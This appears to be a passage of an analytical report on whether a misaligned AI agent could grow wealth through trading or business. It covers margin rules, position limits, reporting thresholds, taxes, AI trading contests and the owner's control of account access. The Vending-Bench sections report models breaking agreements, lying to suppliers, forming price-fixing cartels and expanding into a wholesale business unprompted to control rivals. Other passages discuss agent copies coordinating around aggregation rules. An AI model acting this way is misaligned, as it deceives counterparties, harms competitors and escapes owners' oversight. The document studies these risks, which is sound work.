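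The result depends on strong conditions. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley let traders choose how much to save, and assumed that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds and that markets are complete, meaning people can trade on every possible outcome. If traders are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs survive and those with persistently worse beliefs lose their share of wealth, whatever their attitudes to risk. If patience differs, a more patient trader with somewhat worse forecasts can still win by saving more.

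In incomplete markets, investors with inaccurate beliefs can end up richer than those with accurate ones, even if both are equally patient. For example, overoptimistic investors may save more because they expect high returns. Real markets are incomplete, new investors keep bringing money in, and taxes and spending take it out, so there is little reason to expect one accurate trader to end up with nearly all the wealth.

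Saving may matter more for an AI agent. If an agent reinvested everything while other investors spent 3% of their wealth each year, its share of total wealth would grow even if everyone earned the same returns. Starting with 1% of total wealth, it would need about 150 years to own half.

### Many markets and ordinary businesses

A trader who has reached capacity in one market can look for an edge in another. Ten strategies like the one in the capacity table, each in a separate market, can together use $7.1 billion and earn $474 million a year. Spreading money across markets also helps a trader who has less than that to invest. In one strategy, $711 million earns $47.4 million a year. Divided equally among ten, it earns about $112 million, because price impact falls from 13.3% to 4.2%.

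The capacities add up only if the strategies are separate. Two strategies that buy the same stocks at the same time share one capacity, and so do ten copies of an AI agent that act on the same signal. Dividing the money among several accounts does not help, because the price responds to all their orders together. In the simulated market, five ideal traders earned less in total than a single ideal trader with the same money. Copies would need to coordinate their trades to avoid this shortfall.

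The difficulty of finding new strategies also limits trading profits. A human firm must hire people who understand each market, while an AI agent that can do the research itself might expand faster. It is uncertain how many more profitable strategies the agent would find, because other firms can use similar AI systems to search for them.

Trading firms compete for a limited amount of profit. Non-bank trading firms had combined revenues of $114 billion in 2025, up 45% on the year before, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). Jane Street's revenue equaled about a third of that. The US economy alone produces roughly $30 trillion of goods and services a year, so an agent running an ordinary business has a much larger market to grow into.

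A business doesn't face the square-root law when it sells a product. It may have to cut prices or advertise more to win customers, but its cost per customer can also fall as it grows. A software company, for example, can often serve another customer at very little cost. It can then use its profits to enter other industries, whereas a trading strategy that depends on one price pattern is harder to expand.

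The amount one manager can oversee may also limit profits. *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (Lucas, 1978) models firms that gain less and less from growth for this reason. AI agents that can run many copies of themselves might weaken that limit, although the copies would cost money to run and could all make the same mistake.

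## Legal and broker limits set in fixed amounts

Neither margin rules nor market size limits how much an account can be worth. Many other financial rules set limits in fixed amounts, but most apply to a position in one product, a single order or a single purchase.

### Position limits in commodity futures

A speculative position limit is the largest position in a commodity that a trader may hold without an exemption, such as one for hedging a business risk. The CFTC sets federal limits on futures and related contracts for 25 physical commodities, including corn, crude oil and gold. Exchanges set their own limits, which cannot be higher than the federal ones where both apply.

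Congress has authorised federal position limits since 1936. According to the CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021), these limits are meant to prevent excessive speculation that causes sudden or unreasonable changes in a commodity's price. They therefore restrict a trader's share of one market, regardless of the trader's wealth.

Limits are tightest in the "spot month", the final period before a contract expires, when a trader with a large position could demand more of the commodity than sellers can deliver. The table shows some of the limits for September 2026 contracts from *Effective Dates for Spot Month Position Limits* (2026) by CME Group, which runs four US futures exchanges.

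| Product | Spot-month limit (contracts) | Size of one contract | Largest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 1,200 | 5,000 bushels | 6 million bushels |
| Crude oil | 6,000, falling to 4,000 | 1,000 barrels | 6 million barrels, falling to 4 million |
| Gold | 6,000 | 100 ounces | 600,000 ounces |
| Palladium | 50 | 100 ounces | 5,000 ounces |
| US Treasury bonds | 75,000 | $100,000 face value | $7.5 billion face value |

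Outside the spot month, the position limit for corn is 57,800 contracts, for any one month and for all months combined. That is 289 million bushels, worth about $1.16 billion at an assumed price of $4 a bushel. If the exchange required $2,000 of margin per contract, a trader could reach the limit with about $116 million of equity.

If the price of corn then rose by 10%, the trader's equity would double to about $231 million, but the trader could not buy another corn contract. From then on, profit from corn could grow only linearly, as under any fixed limit on exposure.

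The trader could put the new money into soybeans instead, where the limit is 27,300 contracts, or about $1.4 billion at $10 a bushel. After reaching that limit, the trader could move on to wheat, cattle, metals and the stock market. US law sets no comparable limit on how many ordinary shares a person may own, although exchanges limit positions in stock options.

Position limits can also rise over time. CME Group's *Amendments to the CBOT, COMEX, and NYMEX Position Limit* (2021) doubled the spot-month limit for corn from 600 contracts to 1,200 and raised the limit outside the spot month from 33,000 to 57,800. The new federal limits outside the spot month are based on open interest, the number of contracts outstanding. FundApps' *CFTC position limits changes part 2* gives the formula as 10% of the first 50,000 contracts and 2.5% of the rest, so a limit of 57,800 implies open interest of about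 2.16 million contracts. The limit depends on the size of the market, so a trader's own profits do not raise it.

As of June 2026, the federal limits still dated from the 2021 rule, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 150* (2021). Exchanges have made smaller changes since 2021. For example, CME Group (2025) announced a higher spot-month limit, starting in January 2026, for a Brazilian soybean contract.

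The UK has narrowed its limits from all commodity derivatives to 14 critical contracts and others related to them. From July 6, 2026, trading venues set these limits instead of the financial regulator, according to *Little News is Good News* (2026) by FIA, the futures industry association.

### Adding up accounts

A trader cannot avoid a position limit by opening more accounts. CME Group's *Position Limits and Accountability Levels* (2025) requires traders to add together all positions in accounts where they control the trading or own at least 10%. People who act under an express or implied agreement count as one trader.

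If a firm's AI agent traded corn for three clients who held 30,000, 20,000 and 10,000 contracts, the firm would probably count as controlling all 60,000. It would be 2,200 over the limit, even if none of the clients knew about the others.

The rule is harder to apply to copies of one AI model that unrelated owners run separately. CFTC regulations also require a person to add up accounts with substantially identical trading strategies, but only if that person holds or controls them. CFTC staff extended relief from this requirement in July 2025, except for people who deliberately evade the limits. If copies of a misaligned agent coordinated without their owners' knowledge, it is unclear whether that would count as an agreement between persons.

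A company and its subsidiary can count their positions separately, each under its own limit, if they trade independently. They must not know about each other's trading decisions or share the employees who make them, and their trading systems must be separate. A single agent that controlled trading in both businesses could not honestly meet these conditions.

Some limits also apply separately on each exchange. In the spot month, a trader may hold 2,000 physically settled natural gas contracts, 2,000 cash-settled contracts on each of three exchanges, and the equivalent of another 2,000 in private swaps, for a total of 10,000. A trader who holds no physically settled contracts may hold 10,000 cash-settled contracts on each exchange and the equivalent of 10,000 in swaps, for a total of 40,000.

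An ordinary business can exceed a limit to hedge. A grain company that owns 400 million bushels of corn could sell 80,000 futures contracts against it if the exchange approved an exemption. The permitted hedge grows with the company's inventory, so it can rise as the company gets richer. However, the hedge offsets the company's exposure to the price of corn.

Regulators and exchanges enforce the limits strictly, and FIA notes that a trader's intent is irrelevant. In September 2024 the CFTC fined a commodity company $1.5 million for exceeding natural gas limits, and an exchange fined it another $1 million. Small traders face penalties too. FX News Group's *CME Group fines retail trader for alleged position limit violations* describes a retail trader who held the equivalent of 332.7 feeder cattle contracts in January 2026, above the limit of 300.

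### Accountability levels

For many products, exchanges use accountability levels instead of position limits. A trader may exceed these levels without breaking a rule, but the exchange can then ask about the position's size, the strategy behind it and any hedging. If the trader doesn't answer, the exchange can order a reduction.

CME Group's rules also let the exchange order anyone who exceeds an accountability level to stop adding to the position or to reduce it. By exceeding the level, the trader automatically agrees to obey such an order, though the exchange would normally contact them first.

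The amounts can be small. In a filing on event contracts, which pay out if a stated event occurs, CME Group (2025) set the accountability level for each at 250,000 one-dollar contracts, or $250,000. Some products have neither a limit nor an accountability level.

An accountability level could be more useful than a position limit against a misaligned agent, because someone at the exchange might ask why the agent wants the position. But the review covers only one product on one group of exchanges, so an exchange might never question a trader with moderate positions in many products.

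Exchanges also set reportable levels. Once a trader's position in a product reaches that level, the firm that clears the trades must report the trader's positions in that product to the exchange every day. The reports show the exchange who holds large positions but don't limit their size.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, or that give customers access to one. The broker's systems must block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a credit or capital threshold that the broker set in advance.

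*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) describes the controls' purpose as limiting the broker's own financial exposure. The SEC says a broker without them could endanger its own finances, other firms and the stability of the financial system.

The rule addresses accidents like the one at Knight Capital, a US trading firm. In August 2012 a faulty program there sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight became the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule. Properly set thresholds could also stop a malfunctioning AI agent.

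The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires "appropriate" thresholds for each customer and for the broker itself, but the broker chooses the dollar amounts. Suppose a broker lets a client with $1 million of equity send up to $4 million of orders a day. If the client's equity grows to $10 million, the broker could reasonably raise the threshold to $40 million. So although the threshold is fixed on any given day, it may work like a leverage cap over several years.

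Brokers can also change a threshold at short notice. FINRA's *Market Access* asks firms how they train traders to request "ad hoc credit limit adjustments", which suggests such requests are routine.

FINRA examines how brokers set these limits. Its *Market Access Rule* criticises firms that failed to set reasonable order limits or thresholds, and an earlier edition criticised unreasonable credit limits for institutional customers. A broker that gave a small client a very large threshold could therefore get into trouble. But if the client is profitable and its equity is growing, the broker has a good reason to raise the threshold.

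A threshold on daily orders also does not limit how much a client can accumulate. A client that buys $4 million of stock a day with its own money could own about $1 billion after a year of trading. A broker can include existing positions in its calculation, but it would do so to measure the risk that the client won't repay it.

### Reporting and approval thresholds

Other US rules require large traders and buyers to report to the government, or to get approval before a purchase. The table lists the main ones.

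| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | What it can limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-trader registration (SEC Rule 13h-1) | Trades of 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month | Registration with the SEC, and extra records at the trader's brokers | Nothing |
| Quarterly holdings report (Form 13F) | $100 million of securities on an SEC list, mainly US-listed stocks | A public list of holdings within 45 days of the end of the quarter | Nothing |
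| Report of a large stake (Schedule 13D) | More than 5% of a listed company's voting shares | A public report, normally within five business days | Nothing |
| Merger notification (Hart-Scott-Rodino Act) | A deal worth more than $133.9 million in 2026, up from $126.4 million in 2025 | Notice to the antitrust agencies and a wait, usually of 30 days | That deal |
| Control of a bank | Generally 25% of voting shares, or 10% in some cases | Advance notice to a bank regulator, or its approval | That purchase |

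A successful account could reach the first threshold early. With $5 million of equity and intraday leverage of 4, it could buy $20 million of stock in a day. The SEC would then know who the trader was and could get its trading records from brokers, but other investors would not see the registration.

Form 13F applies to companies and to people who manage other people's money, so an individual who invests only their own money does not file it. The form also leaves out short positions and most swaps. As a result, the public saw no report of Archegos's very large position in ViacomCBS.

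Some mergers are exempt from notification, including deals below a higher threshold that involve smaller companies. The authorities can challenge a purchase in court if it would substantially reduce competition, but they cannot use this process to stop a company from growing by selling more of its own products.

Banking has a rule that comes closer to a maximum. A bank generally cannot buy a bank based in another state if the combined firm would hold more than 10% of all US deposits. But a bank may pass 10% by attracting deposits itself, as JPMorgan Chase has done. The rule also exempts purchases of failing banks, which allowed JPMorgan to buy First Republic in 2023.

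A regulator can also limit the total size of one firm. In 2018, after years of misconduct at Wells Fargo that included opening accounts customers had not authorised, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets. It lifted the cap in June 2025. The cap applied only to Wells Fargo, and the bank's shareholders could still receive its profits and invest them elsewhere.

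### Antitrust law

US antitrust law does not make size alone an offence. The Supreme Court said so in 1920, when it refused to break up United States Steel, then the country's largest steelmaker. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Court held that a firm monopolises illegally only if it has monopoly power in a particular market and deliberately gained or kept that power by means other than a better product, business skill or historical accident.

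A trading agent could be worth $50 billion without a monopoly in anything, because its money could be spread across thousands of securities. An agent that ran a business would be more likely to face an antitrust case, especially if it bought its rivals or used contracts to exclude them.

Even a firm that loses an antitrust case may not have to shrink. A US court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 the judge ordered Google to share some data with competitors and restricted its exclusive contracts, but declined to make it sell its Chrome browser.

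### Taxes on profit

Taxes take money out of an account, which slows compounding. The US government taxes profit on assets held for a year or less as ordinary income. The top federal rate is 37%, which Congress made permanent in July 2025. In 2026, that rate applies to a single person's taxable income above $640,600.

Suppose an account earns 20% a year, all from short-term trades, and each year its owner uses money from the account to pay 37% of the profit in tax. Equity then grows by 12.6% a year, and $10,000 would take about 97 years to become $1 billion, compared with about 63 years without the tax.

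A tax on profit is a share of the profit, much as a margin requirement is a share of exposure. If an account earns a return of r, taxed at rate τ, equity grows by (1 − τ)r. As long as τ is below 100%, growth stays positive and has no maximum.

The 34-year delay is a little longer than the one a 2:1 leverage cap caused in the earlier example of an unusually strong edge, but investors can reduce it. The US government generally taxes a gain only when the owner sells the asset, so an investor who holds shares for decades can compound the full return until then. It also taxes long-term gains at a lower rate.

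### Unlawful profits and the Jane Street case

Regulators can take profits that a trader gained unlawfully, which US courts and exchanges call disgorgement. In September 2024, for example, the exchange operator ICE fined a trading firm $450,000 for exceeding position limits and related violations, and made it give up $5 million of profit.

India's action against Jane Street involved a much larger amount. On July 3, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued an interim order that barred the firm from the country's securities market and impounded about 48.4 billion rupees ($567 million) of alleged unlawful gains.

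The case mainly concerns Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank stocks. SEBI alleged that on days when index options expired, Jane Street bought large amounts of the stocks and their futures in the morning, which pushed up the index. SEBI also alleged that the firm built a much larger options position at the same time that would gain if the index fell, and sold the stocks and futures later in the day.

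Jane Street deposited the money in an escrow account, and SEBI lifted the trading ban later that month. The firm denies manipulation and has described the trades as index arbitrage, which means profiting from a gap between the prices of the options and the stocks.

Jane Street also appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal. In September 2026 it argued that earlier reviews by the National Stock Exchange and SEBI had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). The firm again denied manipulation in October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026).

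Much of the dispute is about evidence. Jane Street wants trading data and other documents from SEBI, which called the amount requested "absurd" and accused the firm of trying to delay the investigation, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). SEBI also told the tribunal that the interim order could end if Jane Street proved it had not manipulated the market, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street Case SEBI* (2026).

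On October 7, 2026, fifteen months after the order, the tribunal was still hearing the appeal and asked SEBI to specify which documents it had shared beyond its legal obligations. The hearing was due to continue the next day, according to Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026).

SEBI aimed to recover only the gains it considered unlawful. The money it impounded was less than 3% of Jane Street's net trading revenue in 2024, and about 13% of the profit that SEBI calculated Jane Street had made in India between January 2023 and March 2025.

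The trading ban was potentially stronger, because a banned trader cannot use any of its equity in that market. A similar ban could stop a misaligned agent that manipulated prices, at least in one country. But the regulator would first have to detect the misconduct, and it would have no grounds to act against an agent that made its money lawfully.

Fixed legal limits push a growing trader to spread its capital across more markets, and reporting rules let regulators see much of that capital. An account owner can cap its own account, but none of these rules sets a general cap on lawful wealth.

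## What AI agents have earned when running money or a business

A leverage cap lets a profitable account keep growing, so the wealth an AI agent could build under one depends largely on whether it can make a profit. Jane Street and similar firms earn billions from automated trading, but their employees design and supervise the strategies. Since 2025, several companies and universities have tested letting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the decisions themselves. Most of these agents have lost money trading. They have done better running simulated businesses, partly by breaking agreements and lying to suppliers.

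### Alpha Arena

The research company Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a series of public trading contests. The first season began on October 18, 2025 and lasted 17 days. Six models each had $10,000 of real money to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies at Hyperliquid. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, all six received the same instructions and market data, and their only goal was to maximise profit.

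Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices, trading volumes and the state of its account. It could then buy, sell short, hold or close a position, and it chose the size of each trade and its leverage, up to 20 times. The models received no news and had no record of their earlier decisions.

| Model | Reported return | Reported final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | $12,231 |
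| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | $4,126 |

The returns come from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, posted the balances after the contest, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The two sources differ only on the losers. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* also puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%. On either set of figures, the six accounts together lost between 28% and 30% of their money.

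Nof1 published the details of one of Claude's trades. On October 20, Claude's account was worth $12,296 and had about $91,200 of exposure, or about 7.4 times leverage. Three quarters of that exposure was a bitcoin position Claude had opened at 20 times leverage, so a fall of less than 4% from the purchase price would have triggered liquidation. But the price rose, and the trade made about $1,800 before fees.

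If the volatility of the positions was 50% a year, the growth formula behind the Kelly criterion implies that an account with leverage of 7.4 would outgrow cash in the long run only with an edge above 93% a year. Claude's account finished the season well below $10,000.

Trading costs were another problem. In trial runs before the season, the models traded so often for tiny gains that fees largely determined the results. In response, Nof1 told them to make fewer, larger trades and introduced leverage. Even so, Gemini made 238 trades during the season, compared with Qwen's 43.

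The next round ran from November 20 to early December 2025. Eight models traded contracts that track US technology stocks, under four sets of rules. One was a baseline, one required strict limits on losses, one showed the models their rivals' results, and one encouraged high leverage. Each model had $10,000 under each set of rules, for a total of $320,000 across all eight models.

Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the accounts together lost about a third of their money, according to a Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor reprinted. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% when it could see its rivals' results and 12.1% across all four accounts. Qwen, which had won the first season by trading rarely, made 1,418 trades under one set of rules, compared with Grok's 158 under the same rules.

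Azhang concluded that language models cannot make money on their own and need sophisticated software and data to have a chance. Sina reported in late November 2026 that Nof1 had not yet started its second full season.

### The Hong Kong test and other contests

A test at the University of Hong Kong produced smaller gains and losses. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes ten models that traded major currencies, precious metals and a US stock index at live prices. Each started with $100,000 in April 2026 and had the same tools and leverage settings.

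HKU Business School reported that results after six weeks ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek. GPT and GLM roughly broke even, while Claude and MiniMax had substantial losses. The three most profitable models, Qwen, Kimi and Seed, each made between 500 and 800 trades, while DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000. DeepSeek had come second in Alpha Arena's first season but did not repeat that success in the Hong Kong test, which used a newer version of the model.

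The blog Flat Circle compared 11 public contests in which AI models traded or made other market decisions. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made a profit in only two of them.

The first result is weak evidence of skill. If eight models in a contest each have an independent one in three chance of making a profit by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (2/3)^8, or 96%. The median is harder to attribute to luck, because one lucky winner hardly affects it.

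### Two fleets of trading agents

The largest public record, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), covers thousands of accounts. In it, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues analysed two groups of agents that their company, DX Research Group, ran for its users.

In the first group, 3,505 accounts funded with users' real money traded 12 memecoins (cryptocurrency tokens that people buy mainly to speculate) for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16.2% finished with a profit, and the median account lost about half its value. High fees made this a harsh test. Each trade cost 2.3%, so an account that traded its whole balance 30 times would lose half of it even if prices never moved.

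The second group of 500 to 599 agents traded perpetual futures at Hyperliquid's live prices from June to August 2026. Most had simulated accounts of $10,000, and a few used real money. By July 26 the group had lost $217,000 in total, and it would still have lost $148,000 without fees. In one week in August, 15% of the active agents made a profit, compared with 53% of Hyperliquid traders with accounts of $1,000 to $100,000.

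These agents typically chose leverage of 5 for each position, meaning the position was five times the margin behind it. Total exposure in the median account was only 0.096 times equity, so most of the money was not at risk at any one time. For example, an account with $10,000 of equity would have $960 of exposure, which needs $192 of margin at leverage of 5.

The agents also did not adjust their leverage for volatility. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions into six groups by the asset's recent volatility, and the median leverage was 5 in every group. The most volatile group was 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest, so for the same edge, the Kelly criterion would have set its leverage about 32 times lower.

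Liquidations ended 3.2% of the positions but caused 74% of the gross losses. Leverage depended mainly on the user's risk setting. Prompting the agents to state how far the price could fall before liquidation didn't make them more careful. Automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, but would still not have made the group profitable. A stricter leverage cap would probably also have helped these agents keep more of their money.

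Better models might not have done much better with the same tools. The researchers replayed 416 recorded situations with three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, although the whole set cost $203.61 to run with Claude Fable 5 and $8.25 with a Qwen model.

At Fable's price, one decision an hour for a year would cost about $4,300, which is 43% of a $10,000 account but only 0.04% of a $10 million account. The cost of running the model is therefore another barrier that matters less as an account grows.

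### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Midway through Alpha Arena's first season, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading in the same cryptocurrencies with similar leverage. About 10% of the random accounts did at least as well as the best model had by then. Prices soon turned, and Qwen lost more than a third of the money it had at midseason.

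The length of the record is the main problem. A strategy's Sharpe ratio is its yearly return above interest divided by its yearly volatility. Over T years, the expected gain from skill grows in proportion to T, while the typical size of the random part grows in proportion to √T. Dividing the first by the second gives the expected t-statistic, a standard measure of how far a result stands out from chance:

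t = Sharpe ratio × √T

Researchers often require a t-statistic of at least 2 as evidence of skill, which a trader with no skill would reach by luck about 2% of the time. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would take (2/0.5)², or 16, years to reach that threshold.

| Sharpe ratio | Time to reach an expected t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 5.9 | 6 weeks |
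| 9.3 | 17 days |

Luck can push the t-statistic up or down, so after 16 years the strategy has only about an even chance of a t-statistic above 2. It needs about 32 years for an 80% chance. Thorp's funds, with a Sharpe ratio a little above 2, would have needed only about nine months to reach an expected t-statistic of 2.

More entrants also mean more good results from luck alone. If 32 accounts with no skill traded independently, the chance that at least one reached a t-statistic of 2 would be about 52%.

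Trading more often shortens the wait only if the extra trades are separate sources of profit. Positions that agents open on the same day tend to rise and fall together. Barton and colleagues found that treating every position as independent made their results look about 2.5 times as precise as they were. In one comparison, two identical agents ran on schedules 15 minutes apart. One lost $88 and the other gained $21.

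Account owners, like researchers, have difficulty telling skill from luck. An owner who gives more capital to whichever agent had the best quarter will often reward luck. A cautious owner might wait years for convincing evidence of skill, though a very strong edge would be detectable sooner.

### Historical tests and profitable exceptions

Testing a strategy on past data can provide a longer record, but a language model's training data may include what happened next. If a model trained in 2026 is tested on trading in March 2020, its training data already includes accounts of the market crash.

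Wang (2026) tried to remove this advantage in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. Wang showed the models each headline only after the minute it was published, and ran each period both with and without identifying information. Six models traded US stocks through a rally, a bear market and a crash, in 91 runs.

No run produced a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and common investment styles would explain. In the median run, those exposures accounted for 78% of the return. The stocks the models chose did no better than random stocks from the same sector. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

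*Quant-Arena* (2026) instead tested models on a researcher's job. Each model wrote a program that scored stocks using detailed market records, improved it on earlier data, then submitted a final version for testing on 2024 data. No model beat a portfolio with equal amounts of every stock. The best one gained mainly by learning when to stay out of the market.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent's simulated account gained 34.5% between March 11 and August 28, 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. The account had a larger fall along the way than the fund did. It ran on fixed backup rules instead of a language model's judgement, so the gain is not a good measure of the model's skill.

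According to *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), four agents from the trading company Hygentra made money after fees over about six and a half months. The company set the agents' rules and strategies and sells access to such agents, so it has an interest in showing good results.

Public tests may also miss the most successful agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no AI trading bot he tracked had shown a lasting edge. But he expects that when such strategies start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while", because their owners will prefer to keep trading, as ThinkAdvisor reported. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, thinks the same agents would do better inside a leading hedge fund, where they would have better research and faster trading.

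None of the live tests included a model released after August 2026. The tests are good evidence that earlier models with basic tools had no reliable edge, but much weaker evidence about what a newer model could earn with a trading firm's data.

### Vending-Bench

Agents have a better record in simulated business. Vending-Bench 2, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates, orders stock and sets prices. It must also pay a daily fee and deal with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

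Scores have roughly doubled since late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with about $5,478, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,018 in February 2026. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in July, according to TechFeed. That is less than a fifth of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could make.

Opus 5 multiplied its starting money by 22 without any margin loan, so a leverage cap would have made no difference. But a single machine can serve only so many customers. Andon Labs' estimate assumes a steady profit of $206 a day once the business is running well, however much money the operator has saved. If Opus 5 kept averaging about $29 a day, a second year would add another $10,700, which would only roughly double its balance. To keep growing at the same rate, an agent would need more machines or another line of business.

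In a separate version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines and can email one another. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. Opus 5 earned the $11,182 when it ran a machine without competitors, so competition reduced its final balance by more than a third. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) mistakenly gives the $11,182 as a result of the Arena contest.

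### Real shops

Real customers have been harder to manage. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They told it to make a profit by stocking popular products, without letting its balance fall below zero. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the agent as close to success but prone to curious failures. The shop lost money, partly because the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. In a second phase later that year, with newer models and better business software, the shop mostly stopped losing money.

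A kiosk in the offices of The Wall Street Journal did worse. One agent ran it, and a second acted as chief executive. They started with $1,000 and ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, Futurism reported.

These shops used older models than the ones with the best Vending-Bench results, so simulation versus reality isn't the only difference between them. Customers of the real shops also enjoyed testing the agent, but few businesses would knowingly hire a manager whom customers could talk into bad purchases, such as a games console.

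### Broken agreements and lies to suppliers

Some of the simulated profits came from conduct that would be illegal in a real business. In the July contest, the three models paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes.

The incentive to cheat was strong. If three sellers charge $2.15 and share the customers equally, each earns an average of about 22 cents per bottle the three sell. If one of them charges $2.14 and every customer chooses the lowest price, that seller earns 64 cents a bottle.

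Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi, TechFeed reported. Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi and didn't tell it for a week, during which both rivals undercut Kimi's prices. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they let it set their retail prices. When negotiating with suppliers, it falsely claimed to have better offers.

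The wholesale business matters most for the agent's growth because it let Opus 5 earn more than its own machine could and gave it some control over its competitors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a similar attempt by Claude Fable 5, which planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies so it could dictate the rival's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

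It is unclear how much the misconduct added to profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier models and that the company found no deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, but the model also earned less. In the July contest, however, Opus 5 broke far more agreements than Sol and finished behind it.

People also disagree about what the simulation reveals. Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. A model that realises it is in a simulation might treat lying as part of a game. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has shown that AI models can tell simulations from real business the way people tell video games from real life.

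### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

Trading algorithms can also earn excess profits without any agreement. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this in a simulated market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Several traders had private information about an asset's value, and each used a simple form of reinforcement learning to decide how much to trade. The traders couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

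The algorithms often learned to trade less, so each earned more than if they had all traded heavily and competed away most of their profit. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways this can happen.

In the first, the algorithms learn to punish one another. Each trades cautiously while the price is consistent with the others doing the same. If the price moves too far, a sign that someone has traded heavily, they all trade heavily for a while, which lowers everyone's profit. This works only when there is little random trading, because otherwise the algorithms can't tell from the price who has broken the pattern.

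The second way comes from a shared flaw in learning. An algorithm that trades heavily and has bad luck may rate heavy trading as unprofitable and stop trying it, so it never gets the results that would correct the error. If all the traders learn the same way, they become too cautious and their profits rise. This can happen even when random trading is common.

In the experiment by Gufler and colleagues, learning errors reduced profits instead, so the effect depends on the market and the learning method. Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied algorithms much simpler than today's language models.

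Collusion without an agreement is hard to prosecute because US law against price-fixing generally requires an agreement. Such collusion could also arise among agents with unrelated owners. If many owners used copies of the same model, the copies might share biases and restrain their trading in the same way, without exchanging messages that a regulator could find.

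## What could stop a profitable misaligned agent

An AI agent can't legally own money. The account it trades belongs to a person or a firm, and so does any profit. A misaligned agent gains only control over the money, and that control can be partial. An agent may be able to trade with money but not withdraw it, or to spend a few hundred dollars a month but not invest. Margin rules don't distinguish between these kinds of control, but an account owner can restrict which ones an agent has, however much it earns.

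### Robinhood's agentic accounts

On May 27, 2026, the US brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents such as Claude and ChatGPT to its trading platform. According to Robinhood (2026), the agent trades in a separate account and can use only the money in it. The customer gets a notification of each trade, can follow profits and losses as they happen, and can disconnect the agent at any time.

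According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but can place trades only in the agentic one. An agent that sought more capital would therefore know how much the customer had in the other accounts, and could recommend a transfer to the agentic one.

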